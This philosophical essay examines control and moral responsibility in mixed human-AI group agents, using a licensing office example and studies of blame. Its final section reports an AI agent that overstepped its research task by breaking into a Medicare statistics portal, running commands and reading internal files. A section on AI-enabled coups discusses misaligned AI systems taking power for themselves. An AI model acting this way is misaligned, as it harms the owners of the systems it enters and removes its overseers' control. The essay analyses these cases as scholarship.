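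If the owner made every decision herself, one could fairly object that a company like this is only its owner under another name. Pettit distinguishes hands-on control, in which the person at the top directs each step, from arm's-length control, in which routines guide the work and that person stays ready to intervene. Under arm's-length control, the company can reach conclusions about routes and fuel that its owner has never considered, although she could overturn any of them. Pettit himself rejects the inference that the members of a group agent lack control. He writes that they "remain ultimately in charge", but this claim is about the members together and doesn't guarantee much control to any one of them.

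Control, as defined earlier, isn't exclusive. For example, two neighbours who each have a key to a gate can both open it. The missing premise does hold for some other properties, such as ownership. If a company owns a warehouse, its shareholders don't own it.

A stricter definition would make control exclusive. In *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, Szigeti says an agent is in control of something when it is "up to the agent" whether it happens. If that means up to this agent *alone*, at most one party can control the licence. That party is probably not the pair, because the manager could close the office tomorrow. So the inference fails on the looser definition, and on the stricter one the pair probably lacks control, just as its parts do.

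### Arranging and doing

Pettit has an account of how a group and its members can both have control, which Szigeti explains with an example from physics. Water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules hit the glass hard enough to crack it, but if they had missed, others would have cracked it, because the water was boiling. On Pettit's view, the boiling "programs for" the crack, meaning that it guarantees that some molecules or other will break the glass, even though only molecules ever strike it.

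Groups relate to their members in a similar way. Suppose the licensing office has a rule to issue a signed licence whenever both findings are positive, and a rota of officials to sign. Maria signs today, but Tom would have signed if she had been ill or had refused. Neither party's control reduces the other's, because Maria controls whether she signs, while the office controls whether anyone signs.

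Maria can keep her own name off a licence, but she can't stop it from going out. Under Pettit's distinction, members still control what they themselves do, but when a substitute is ready, the group may control the outcome even though the individual doesn't. The fourth line of the argument is therefore partly true in such an office.

Szigeti doubts that this kind of arrangement gives the group control. Suppose that people with a certain social and psychological profile are very likely to commit some crime, so that if one of them doesn't, another will. The profile "programs for" the crime, but it would make no sense to hold a statistic responsible. A natural reply is that a group, unlike a profile, makes its own arrangements. Szigeti answers that individual members issued the group's instructions, as Pettit accepts, so we have to ask again who controlled those earlier acts.

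This objection is hard to answer for the licensing office, because the manager drew up the rota. The fact that someone will always sign is evidence of the manager's control, not the pair's. The objection is weaker against an office that changes its own arrangements, for instance by adding a second check after it licenses a dangerous plant, because a statistical profile doesn't correct itself when it produces bad results.

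### Causes at two levels

Szigeti thinks that a group must actually cause an outcome to control it. He takes up the theory of causation from List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. On this theory, a cause makes a difference to its effect. In relevantly similar situations, the effect occurs if the cause is present and doesn't occur if it is absent.

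They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson card. The card's redness made the difference, not its specific shade, because a card that wasn't crimson might have been another shade of red, and the pigeon would still have pecked.

A committee vote can have the same structure. Seven people vote on a licence, four yes votes are enough to grant it, and five vote yes. If one of the five had voted no, the licence would still have been granted. So the fact that a majority voted yes made the difference, regardless of which members were in that majority.

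List and Menzies prove when causes at one level exclude causes at the other. There are three possibilities:

- **Only the general fact is a cause.** This happens if the effect would survive small changes in how the general fact came about, as with the red card and the five votes.
- **Both are causes.** This happens if the general fact makes a difference but any small change in how it came about would remove the effect.
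- **Only the specific fact is a cause.** If the pigeon has learned to peck at crimson alone, redness isn't enough. Similarly, if an office always does what its director wants, a majority vote makes no difference.

Szigeti uses List and Menzies's theory of how minds relate to brains to pose a dilemma about groups. If only the group-level fact is a cause, the group gains control and its members lose it. His example is the mob that destroyed the Bastille. Many other sets of Parisians could have done it, so the cause was the mob, not its exact make-up. If the facts at both levels are causes, the members keep their control, but the group's causal role adds nothing to theirs.

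The Bastille half of the dilemma is the best argument for the missing premise, but it proves less than it seems to. It rules out the exact combination of members and actions as a cause, but it doesn't rule out one member's action. Suppose the committee of seven also has a chair with a veto, and the chair and five others vote yes. The exact set of supporters still made no difference, since four of the five would have been enough. The committee caused the licence to be granted, but the chair's vote also made a difference, because a veto would have stopped it.

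Exclusion is even less plausible in a pair. In the licensing office, a licence needs both findings, so each finding makes a difference, and so does the office's conclusion. The claim that a group takes control away from its members is more plausible for a crowd of interchangeable people than for two parties with different jobs. The other half of Szigeti's dilemma, which restates the redundancy charge in causal terms, does apply to the pair, because its control over a licence adds nothing to the control its members have.

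Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to the theory and questions whether difference-making causes at two levels can coexist. The chair example doesn't depend on the answer, because it relies only on the ordinary idea that a veto would have stopped the licence.

Even then, a party that makes a difference has control only if it has aims.

### Four ways to run the office

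How much control each party has depends on the procedure. If the official is allowed to overrule the AI system on everything, the official has the final say on every file, even if they seldom overrule it, and the charge of redundancy applies.

However, the official needs to be able to judge when to overrule. An official who can't interpret the engineering data can reject any safety finding but can't tell which ones are wrong. Such an official controls how many licences the office issues, but has much less control over whether it licenses dangerous plants.

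Now suppose that the AI system judges both questions and the official signs. If the official may refuse, and refusing stops the licence, the case is the same as the previous office, except that the official does less. If the official has to sign, or if a colleague would sign instead, the official is in Maria's position. The AI system then controls licences if it has aims concerning them. Otherwise, whoever determines how it judges controls them.

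In the office as first described, each party settles one question. Suppose that the AI system finds the plant safe in 90 per cent of files, that the official finds the legal conditions met in 50 per cent, and that the two findings are statistically independent. Then 100 files will typically divide like this:

| | AI system: safe | AI system: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Official: conditions met | 45 licences; either answer was decisive | 5 refusals; only the AI system's answer was decisive |
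| Official: conditions not met | 45 refusals; only the official's answer was decisive | 5 refusals; neither answer was decisive alone |

An answer is decisive if reversing it alone would change the result. The official's answer is decisive in the 90 files where the AI system answers yes, and the AI system's answer is decisive in the 50 files where the official answers yes. The rule treats the two alike, but the official is decisive almost twice as often because the AI system answers yes more often.

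The table also shows that there are only 5 files in which neither party could have changed the result alone, the ones in which both findings are negative. Even there, each finding was enough to guarantee the refusal. If the findings aren't independent, perhaps because badly run companies tend to have both poor paperwork and unsafe plants, the numbers in the four cells will change, but the totals of 90 and 50 will stay the same.

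Finally, suppose each party still settles one question, but either may reopen the case. An official who thinks a plant unsafe can send the file back with a reason, and the AI system has to reconsider before its finding stands. The AI system can do the same when it finds a problem with the official's reading of the statute. If the AI system changes its finding in a fifth of the files the official returns, the official has gained some influence over safety, which the previous procedure ruled out. The AI system's findings can likewise affect the legal question.

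This office could catch the conflict over solvent and reconsider its earlier judgements, so it is the best candidate of the four for group agency. It also gives both parties more influence over the result than the office that keeps the questions apart does. The members have therefore gained control as the office has become more like an agent, contrary to what the inference suggests.

The office has to limit how often a file can be reopened. If either party could send a file back indefinitely, either could block any licence. If the manager settles deadlocks, the manager controls the hardest cases. If the AI system gives way whenever the official objects, the office has in effect gone back to letting the official overrule everything.

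### What decisiveness leaves out

The figures of 90 and 50 count the files whose outcome would have changed if one answer had been different. They don't show who chose the rule. Suppose the legislature had required at least one of the two conditions instead of both. The official's answer would then be decisive only when the AI system found the plant unsafe. The official's figure would fall from 90 to 10 and the AI system's would stay at 50, even though both gave the same answers as before.

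The figures also don't show who can change the parties. If the developer makes the AI system stricter, so that it passes 60 per cent of plants, the official's figure drops from 90 to 60, and the official may not know about the update. The measure also counts an official who signs everything unread as decisive in 90 files, because a refusal would have stopped those licences.

The figure of 90 also doesn't reflect who can leave. Pettit argues that members of a group agent must knowingly go along with their roles but need not do so voluntarily, since a worker may take a job because the alternative is starvation. An official who would be hard to replace can threaten to resign unless the manager changes the procedure. An official who can't afford to lose the job has the same figure but much less control over how the office works. The AI system can't resign, but its developer may be able to withdraw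 it and so have some of the same bargaining power.

Most importantly for tightly coupled pairs, one party may have shaped the other's judgement. Suppose the AI system also summarises the applicant's documents, and the official reads only the summary. The official's answer remains decisive in 90 files, but the official has no independent way of knowing when to stop a licence. If a favourable summary nearly always leads to a yes, whoever determines what goes into the summaries also has a good deal of control over the legal finding.

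An AI system's summaries can influence an official without reducing the official's control. A summary that draws attention to a forged signature helps the official achieve a goal the official already had. Control depends partly on whether the official could discover that a summary was misleading, for example by reading a random sample of the original files, and would then change how the office used the system.

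### The developer's place

Whether control belongs to the pair depends partly on whether the company that built the AI system is a member of the group. Pettit's condition on membership gives some guidance, since it requires members to knowingly play the parts that the group's organisation gives them and to accept that others will play theirs.

Suppose the developer's engineers attend the office's monthly review and change the safety threshold only if the review agrees. They take part in the office's procedure, so they are plausibly members, and the group is larger than a pair. Now suppose the company instead tightens the threshold overnight because it fears lawsuits. It affects licences in line with its own aims, and none of the office's procedures constrain it, so it is an outside controller, like a bank that can force a borrower to sell its factories.

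The developer can also be neither. It might release an update to make the system faster and accidentally change the system's findings about old tanks. The developer may have been careless, but it wasn't in control of the licences, because it had no aim concerning them and didn't know how the update was affecting them.

Pettit's condition also raises a difficulty about the AI system. He is writing about human groups, which he contrasts with ant colonies. He thinks a colony can be an agent even though each ant contributes more or less mechanically. If the AI system can't knowingly go along with its role, the official contributes to the office as a person does to a company, but the AI system contributes more as an ant does to a colony. Pettit's account neither rules out nor describes a mixed agent of this kind.

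Enlarging the group to include everyone with influence over the licences may not avoid the problem, because these people have no shared project. Nyholm asks who can stop a machine, who can update it and who is best placed to watch it, and the answers may differ. Here the manager can switch the system off, the company can change how it judges, and the official sees the results. The manager wants a short queue, the company wants to sell the same system to 200 other offices, and the official wants to follow the statute. They all work with the AI system, but they may never have spoken to one another.

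Pettit's group agents have procedures that keep their aims and judgements consistent. The manager, the company and the official share no such procedures, so the wider group is probably not an agent, even though it contains everyone who has control. The pair is more plausibly an agent, but others outside it have some of the control over what it does.

### Ruling through an AI system

A head of government might replace the ministers and senior civil servants with an AI system that drafts decrees, deploys the police and answers petitions. If a change in what the head of government wanted would reliably change the decrees, the head of government rules. Calling the government a mixed group agent would only give the ruler a way to avoid blame.

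The officials whom the system replaced had some control of their own. Pettit says that what a group's spokesperson says binds members as long as they don't leave or revolt. A police chief could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A deputy might have obeyed it, but the head of government could replace only so many people. An AI system that always obeyed would remove this limit. The head of government could then have more control than a dictator who depends on human officials.

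The human member of a team could also have little control, even with a veto. If a head of government learns about the country only from the AI system's reports and approves nearly everything it proposes, each approval is still decisive, since a veto would stop the decree. But the head of government relies on the system to know what to veto, like an official who reads only summaries. A better test of control would be to ask for something the system has not proposed, such as cheaper bread, and send someone to the market to check the price. If prices don't fall and the reports claim that they have, the head of government has lost control of the reports as well as the price of bread.

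*AI-enabled coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, is about how a small group of people could use AI to seize power. It therefore assigns control to those people and treats the AI as their means. A comment on the version posted to the forum LessWrong argues that anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust the AI, and can't easily use other people to control it. The attempt would thus make it much easier for misaligned systems, whose aims conflict with those of the people they work for, to take power for themselves. The comment adds that if AI systems took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed it to that person, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

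On the day of the coup, an outcome in which the conspirators rule might look the same as one in which the AI systems do. In both, the conspirators and the AI systems act together very efficiently, and one could describe them as a group agent that has captured the state. If the systems then obey the conspirators, this is only another name for a human dictatorship. If they don't, describing them as a group agent obscures the most important fact about the case, which is that the conspirators and the AI had different aims and the AI's prevailed. Either way, one would still have to look at the conspirators and the AI systems separately to know who ruled the country.

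### When nobody seizes control

Humans could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. They say people keep these systems serving human interests both explicitly, through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting, and implicitly, because the systems need people to work and think for them.

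Buying coffee is one of their examples. Farmers, drivers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, maintain a supply chain that brings people the coffee they want. Consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. If AI systems did that work better and more cheaply, wages would fall, and people would have less influence over what the economy produces. Similarly, a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needed. Companies might see the danger and still hand decisions to AI, because those that insisted on close human oversight would lose to competitors that didn't.

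Kulveit and colleagues are worried about people losing the influence they have together, which is different from neither member of a pair having control. No single coffee drinker controls the coffee trade even today. A measure of decisiveness would also miss much of the change, because the state could stop depending on citizens' work while they kept their votes and every vote counted for as much as before.

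Kulveit and colleagues consider whether power might end up with a few humans or pass to AI systems. The group-agent view suggests a third possibility, that neither has control. A company with human and AI directors might pursue a policy that none of them individually supports, as the three workers in List and Pettit's example would have done. Replacing the human directors or retraining any one of the AI systems might leave the policy in place, because it would depend on how the company combined its directors' judgements. The group-agent description therefore matters in practice, because the remedy would have to include changing the procedure for combining those judgements.

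However, this doesn't make the outcome any better for people. Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. A person can be disempowered in this sense while belonging to a group agent that has control. For example, someone could sit on the board of a powerful company with human and AI directors but have no share of its control, if the AI directors always had enough votes without them.

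The description of a group agent also doesn't fit the economy as a whole. Companies have procedures for setting aims and revising judgements, but the many companies, states and households in an economy pursue different aims, and no procedure reconciles them. If people lost their influence over the economy, that influence would not have to pass to a larger agent. AI systems might come to do nearly all the work while no person or AI system could steer the result.

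How likely this is depends on assumptions that a theory of agency can't test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, and their clearest figures describe the present. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A sustained fall in labour's share would be evidence for the mechanism they propose, but it would not show who, if anyone, had gained the influence that workers were losing.

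## Whether a mixed group can be held responsible

Controlling an outcome is different from being responsible for it. A toddler who grabs the steering wheel may control where the car goes, but nobody can fairly blame her for the crash. Porter's drunk driver is responsible for hitting a child despite having had little control by then. So even if the neighbours of a burnt-out plant had a complete account of who controls the licensing office's decisions, they still wouldn't know whom to blame.

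Most philosophers who write about mixed groups care more about blame than about control, because they worry about responsibility gaps, harms for which it seems we can't fairly blame anybody. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines the term more broadly, as a mismatch between how much responsibility there is according to leading theories and how much there should be according to strong intuitions. On that definition, a gap can be partial, as when several people each deserve a little blame but the total still seems too small.

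The problem is older than AI. Nearly two hundred people drowned when a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987. Pettit points out that an inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual who was seriously enough at fault. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) explains why AI makes such cases harder. Since Aristotle, philosophers have tied responsibility to control and knowledge. People who hand decisions to a learning system give up some of both, and even its programmers are often surprised by what it does. Pooling the knowledge of everyone involved doesn't help if they still couldn't have predicted the result.

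A group agent that can deserve blame could bear the responsibility that no individual bears, so it matters whether a group can still deserve blame once some of its members are AI systems.

### Where a mixed group gets its moral grasp

Storrs-Fox begins with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a known risk. Many doctors, managers and politicians contributed. Each one's share of the blame may be small, because they were under pressure and understood only part of the situation. He thinks that only the British state is fully culpable. He then asks what would happen if AI systems filled many of the posts in such an organisation:

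1. An agent deserves blame only if it can grasp moral matters, which present AI systems arguably can't do.
2. A group of people grasps moral matters through its members. Boeing's staff can recognise that the company was wrong to cut corners, and Boeing can act on this by hiring more experienced safety inspectors.
3. A mixed group can still have this grasp, because its remaining human members can provide it.
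4. But an agent is to blame for a particular act only if it had the capacity to bring its moral grasp to bear on that act.
5. A mixed group has that capacity only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

It follows that a mixed group with people in the wrong positions is not to blame for what it does, however bad the results. Storrs-Fox therefore wants regulators and corporate leaders to make sure that people are in the right positions. He also thinks that a well-structured mixed group can close responsibility gaps, because the group can answer for what its AI members do. He thinks this is often a reason to require that, as far as possible, AI agents act only as members of such groups.

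He doesn't specify which roles humans need to fill, and the licensing office shows why that is difficult. The official may understand very well what a fire would do to the neighbours. But if the official only reads the statute, the office can't use that understanding when it decides whether the plant is safe. Adding the official's signature at the end would not help much, since the official can't tell which safety findings are dangerous. It would help more if the official decided how cautious the AI system should be when data are missing, read its reasons in a sample of files, and could reopen a case.

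Under this argument, a company also seems to benefit from removing people from its decisions. Storrs-Fox could answer that people in the company brought about the removal, so the company is to blame for it. This answer works if the directors set out to avoid blame, but it works less well if the company replaced one inspector at a time over ten years and each replacement looked sensible.

If a human member is well enough placed for the group to deserve blame, that human may deserve it too. In the blood scandal, so many people did so much wrong that blaming individuals did not account for all of it. A pair has only one official, and if that official understood the danger and could have stopped the licence, blaming the official may account for nearly all of the wrongdoing. Blaming the group therefore adds more in a health service than in a two-member office.

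Similarly, Brown argues in another work in progress that a group's moral properties, such as blameworthiness, obligations and rights, depend on those of its members and can't arise in a group whose members have none. A mixed group can have such a property only if morally capable members are suitably distributed across the relevant roles and remain causally and normatively connected to what the group does. On Brown's account of membership by role, an AI system that takes over an official's post becomes a member, but it doesn't bring the official's moral capacities with it. A company could therefore replace its staff with AI systems one by one and always have enough members, but at some point nobody could fairly blame it for anything.

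One objection is that a group can have features its members lack, since the licensing office can reach a conclusion that neither member accepts. But the office builds that conclusion from its members' findings. If no member could make a moral judgement, the office would have nothing to build one from. A stronger objection is that AI systems might learn to make such judgements. Storrs-Fox's claim concerns present and near-future systems, and Brown requires morally capable members but does not require them to be human.

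### Engineered values

Hakli and Mäkelä think better engineering would not make a robot responsible. In an earlier paper, *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they argue that even if engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values, it might not be responsible for what it did, because it matters how an agent came to have these capacities.

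The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth, who are colleagues. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect.

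The brainwashers erased Beth's earlier values, but a new robot has none to erase. Mele addresses this difference with a case in which a devil creates an agent that already has values it cannot shed. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like this agent. Even a robot that learns nearly everything from experience needs an objective, such as a reward function to maximise, before it can start learning. Engineers supply that objective and the robot can't get rid of it, so Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the robot is not responsible for actions rooted in it.

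People don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of outside influence on a person's character matters, not the mere fact of it. A soldier's son may absorb his tyrannical father's values and become a mercenary, then later reject those values and campaign for peace. But Hakli and Mäkelä also accept that compulsion needn't come from another agent. Evolution gave babies a dislike of pain that they didn't choose and can't shed, and this seems to count as compelled too. Hakli and Mäkelä would have to explain why adults with such drives are responsible for what they do if a robot with a reward function is not.

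Hakli and Mäkelä's 2019 paper applies the argument to mixed groups. Christian Neuhäuser had suggested that people and machines can form hybrid collective agents that meet the conditions for moral agency, and that the machines in them bear some of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that robots can't be partly responsible if they can't be moral agents. They also argue that a hybrid group as a whole could not be morally responsible.

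The reply about shares is convincing if one accepts the premise, but it doesn't show that the whole group escapes responsibility. The official in the licensing office had an ordinary upbringing, and Storrs-Fox's argument requires only the official, not the AI system, to have a moral grasp. If one engineered part were enough to disqualify a group, one might expect a group designed entirely by people to be even more clearly disqualified. Most corporations are designed this way, with founders choosing a purpose before the corporation has any procedures for reflecting on it.

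However, corporations can often abandon their original purpose. A firm founded to mine coal can vote to close its mines and build wind farms. If, as one might object, the shareholders made that change and not the firm, then the problem is that the firm's members control it, not that it was designed.

Hakli and Mäkelä make a separate argument against holding corporations responsible. They argue that members create a group to serve their own purposes, design its decision procedure, and remain in control of what they do on its behalf. The group may hold attitudes that its members don't, but only because they designed it to, so the members are ultimately responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä say this argument doesn't fully apply to robots, because robots at some point begin to act without continuous human control.

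A mixed group fits neither argument well. Its human members weren't engineered, and they may not continuously control what its AI members do. Those who think that only individuals can be responsible will still trace all responsibility back to people. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues instead that states and other formal organisations can be moral agents in their own right because they can deliberate, reflect on what they do and act accordingly, whereas present AI systems can't. If she is right, an organisation doesn't automatically stop being responsible when it adds an AI member, but it might if the AI replaced the deliberation that made the organisation a moral agent.

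### Conditions for high-stakes systems

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, reports his proposal that regulators permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if at least one of two conditions is met. The first is that engineers have built the system to function as a moral agent, which means that it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the relevant knowledge and controls its own acts. The second is that somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability for the harm it does, even harm for which that person is not fully to blame. Owners of food companies sometimes bear this kind of liability. List adds that such liability would encourage developers to build safer systems.

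The comment argues that the rule is too strict. Nobody yet knows how to build a moral AI system, and a medical system that falls short of that standard may still make fewer mistakes than doctors. Banning it would harm patients, and regulators could instead monitor such systems and withdraw the dangerous ones. The comment also objects to liability agreements. The gap arises because nobody is fully to blame, so an agreement closes it by making someone liable for more than their share of the blame. The comment thinks this is especially unfair in List's high-stakes cases, since a mistaken military strike can do far more damage than bad food. It recommends no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without holding anyone liable, but concedes that other fields may have no equivalent.

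Insurance would pay an injured patient's bills, but it would not settle whether anybody had wronged her, so any gap in blame would remain. Compensation may be all she is owed if everyone took due care. But if the developer skipped its tests, she still has a complaint against it after her bills are paid.

The comment also notes that the directors of a company have agreed to answer for it, whereas nobody has agreed to answer for an adaptive medical tool, which may change after it leaves its programmers in ways the hospital doesn't notice. It concludes that the most plausible version of List's rule simply applies company law to the people behind the AI system, which leaves List with little that is specific to AI. But a hospital or licensing office with AI members is already an organisation with people who have agreed to answer for it, so his second condition is easier to meet there than for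 an AI system on its own.

### How people assign blame

Ordinary people readily blame machines. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) report three studies with 628 participants in total. They read stories about driving, medicine or the military in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third, the more they blamed either agent, the less they blamed the other.

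*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines cases in which one party instructs the other. In the first study, 50 people from Britain and the United States read about a user who tells an AI system to make money. The system does so by hacking into bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI system average ratings of 80.4 as a cause and 78.4 for blame, and gave the user 42.2 as a cause and 45 for blame.

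Their second study varied who chose the goal and who chose the means, with between 52 and 56 people reading each version:

| Version of the story | Cause: AI system | Cause: user | Blame: AI system | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chooses the goal, AI system chooses the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI system chooses both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

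How far people saw the AI system as the cause changed most when it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. In a further study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI system gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause, even when the human and the AI system did the same thing. When the story included the developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but the AI system's rating didn't fall.

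Meier and colleagues found that people treat humans and machines equally, while Carro and Lagnado found that people hold humans more responsible for the same act. The difference may be due to the stories the studies used, since an agent that follows instructions may seem less autonomous if it is a machine.

Neither result shows whom it would be fair to blame. People also blame things that can't be morally responsible, such as the weather, so a participant who gives an AI system 73 out of 100 may mean only that it was the source of the problem. Carro and Lagnado also asked participants to rate each party separately, so nobody could blame the user and the AI system as a unit. The pattern in Meier and colleagues' third study still matters in practice, because if blaming a machine makes people blame the human less, a company may benefit from saying that its AI system acted on its own.

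### The Medicare break-in

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public interface. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

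OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He apologised that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as adding, "Our response here was not good enough."

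Responsibility for the slow response is the easier of the two to assign. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. People at the company knew about the break-in and waited. If companies can deserve blame, OpenAI can deserve it for this delay. Someone who thinks only individuals can deserve blame will want to know who decided to wait.

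By List and Pettit's definition, the break-in was the agent's act, because the agent had a goal, met an obstacle and found another way. But on Storrs-Fox's view, the agent can't deserve blame unless it can grasp moral matters, and on Hakli and Mäkelä's view, it couldn't deserve blame even if it could grasp them.

The break-in might also have been OpenAI's act, if the agent was a member of OpenAI. By Brown's test the agent was not a member, since nothing suggests that it had the power to decide anything in the company's name. Even if it had been, Storrs-Fox would ask whether OpenAI could have applied its moral understanding to the break-in. The company discovered the break-in almost two months later. His account implies that OpenAI was not to blame for the break-in itself, unless somebody could have noticed and intervened during the run.

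OpenAI may still be to blame for letting it happen. Someone decided to give the agent internet access without the usual safeguards, and people could have applied moral judgement to that decision. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, says in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that the company could have prevented such hacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* suggests more mildly that an agent researching public information may not need unrestricted access.

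Under Köhler's norms for instruments, OpenAI's responsibility depends on whether it took due care given what it knew in June. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, draws a similar comparison with a tiger's owner, who may not intend any harm but is responsible for failing to lock the cage. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face only in July, so that attack could not have served as a warning. But a system that developers build to overcome obstacles might well try to get past a blocked website. The charge of carelessness therefore seems plausible, but it depends on what OpenAI had already seen its agents do.

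The case would have been a better test of mixed groups if an AI system had been responsible for notifying governments. Suppose OpenAI had let a system decide when to send such warnings, and the system had waited a month to gather more facts. Under Brown's test, the system would have been a member and the delay would have been OpenAI's own decision. Under Storrs-Fox's test, OpenAI would have been to blame for the delay only if people were placed so that the company could have judged whether waiting was right.

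Criminal law was hard to apply to the real case. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't legally have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the company or person that deployed it, which is very hard if the agent did something they neither directed nor foresaw. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

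In November, the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* lists mandatory reporting and possible changes to criminal law among them. According to HeadTopics, one option is a separate offence of failing to prevent such harm. The wrong would be the company's failure to act, so a prosecutor might not have to attribute the agent's aims to anyone. The comment on List objects to making people liable for more than their share of the blame. Whether that objection applies to this offence depends on whether a company that took every reasonable precaution would have a defence.
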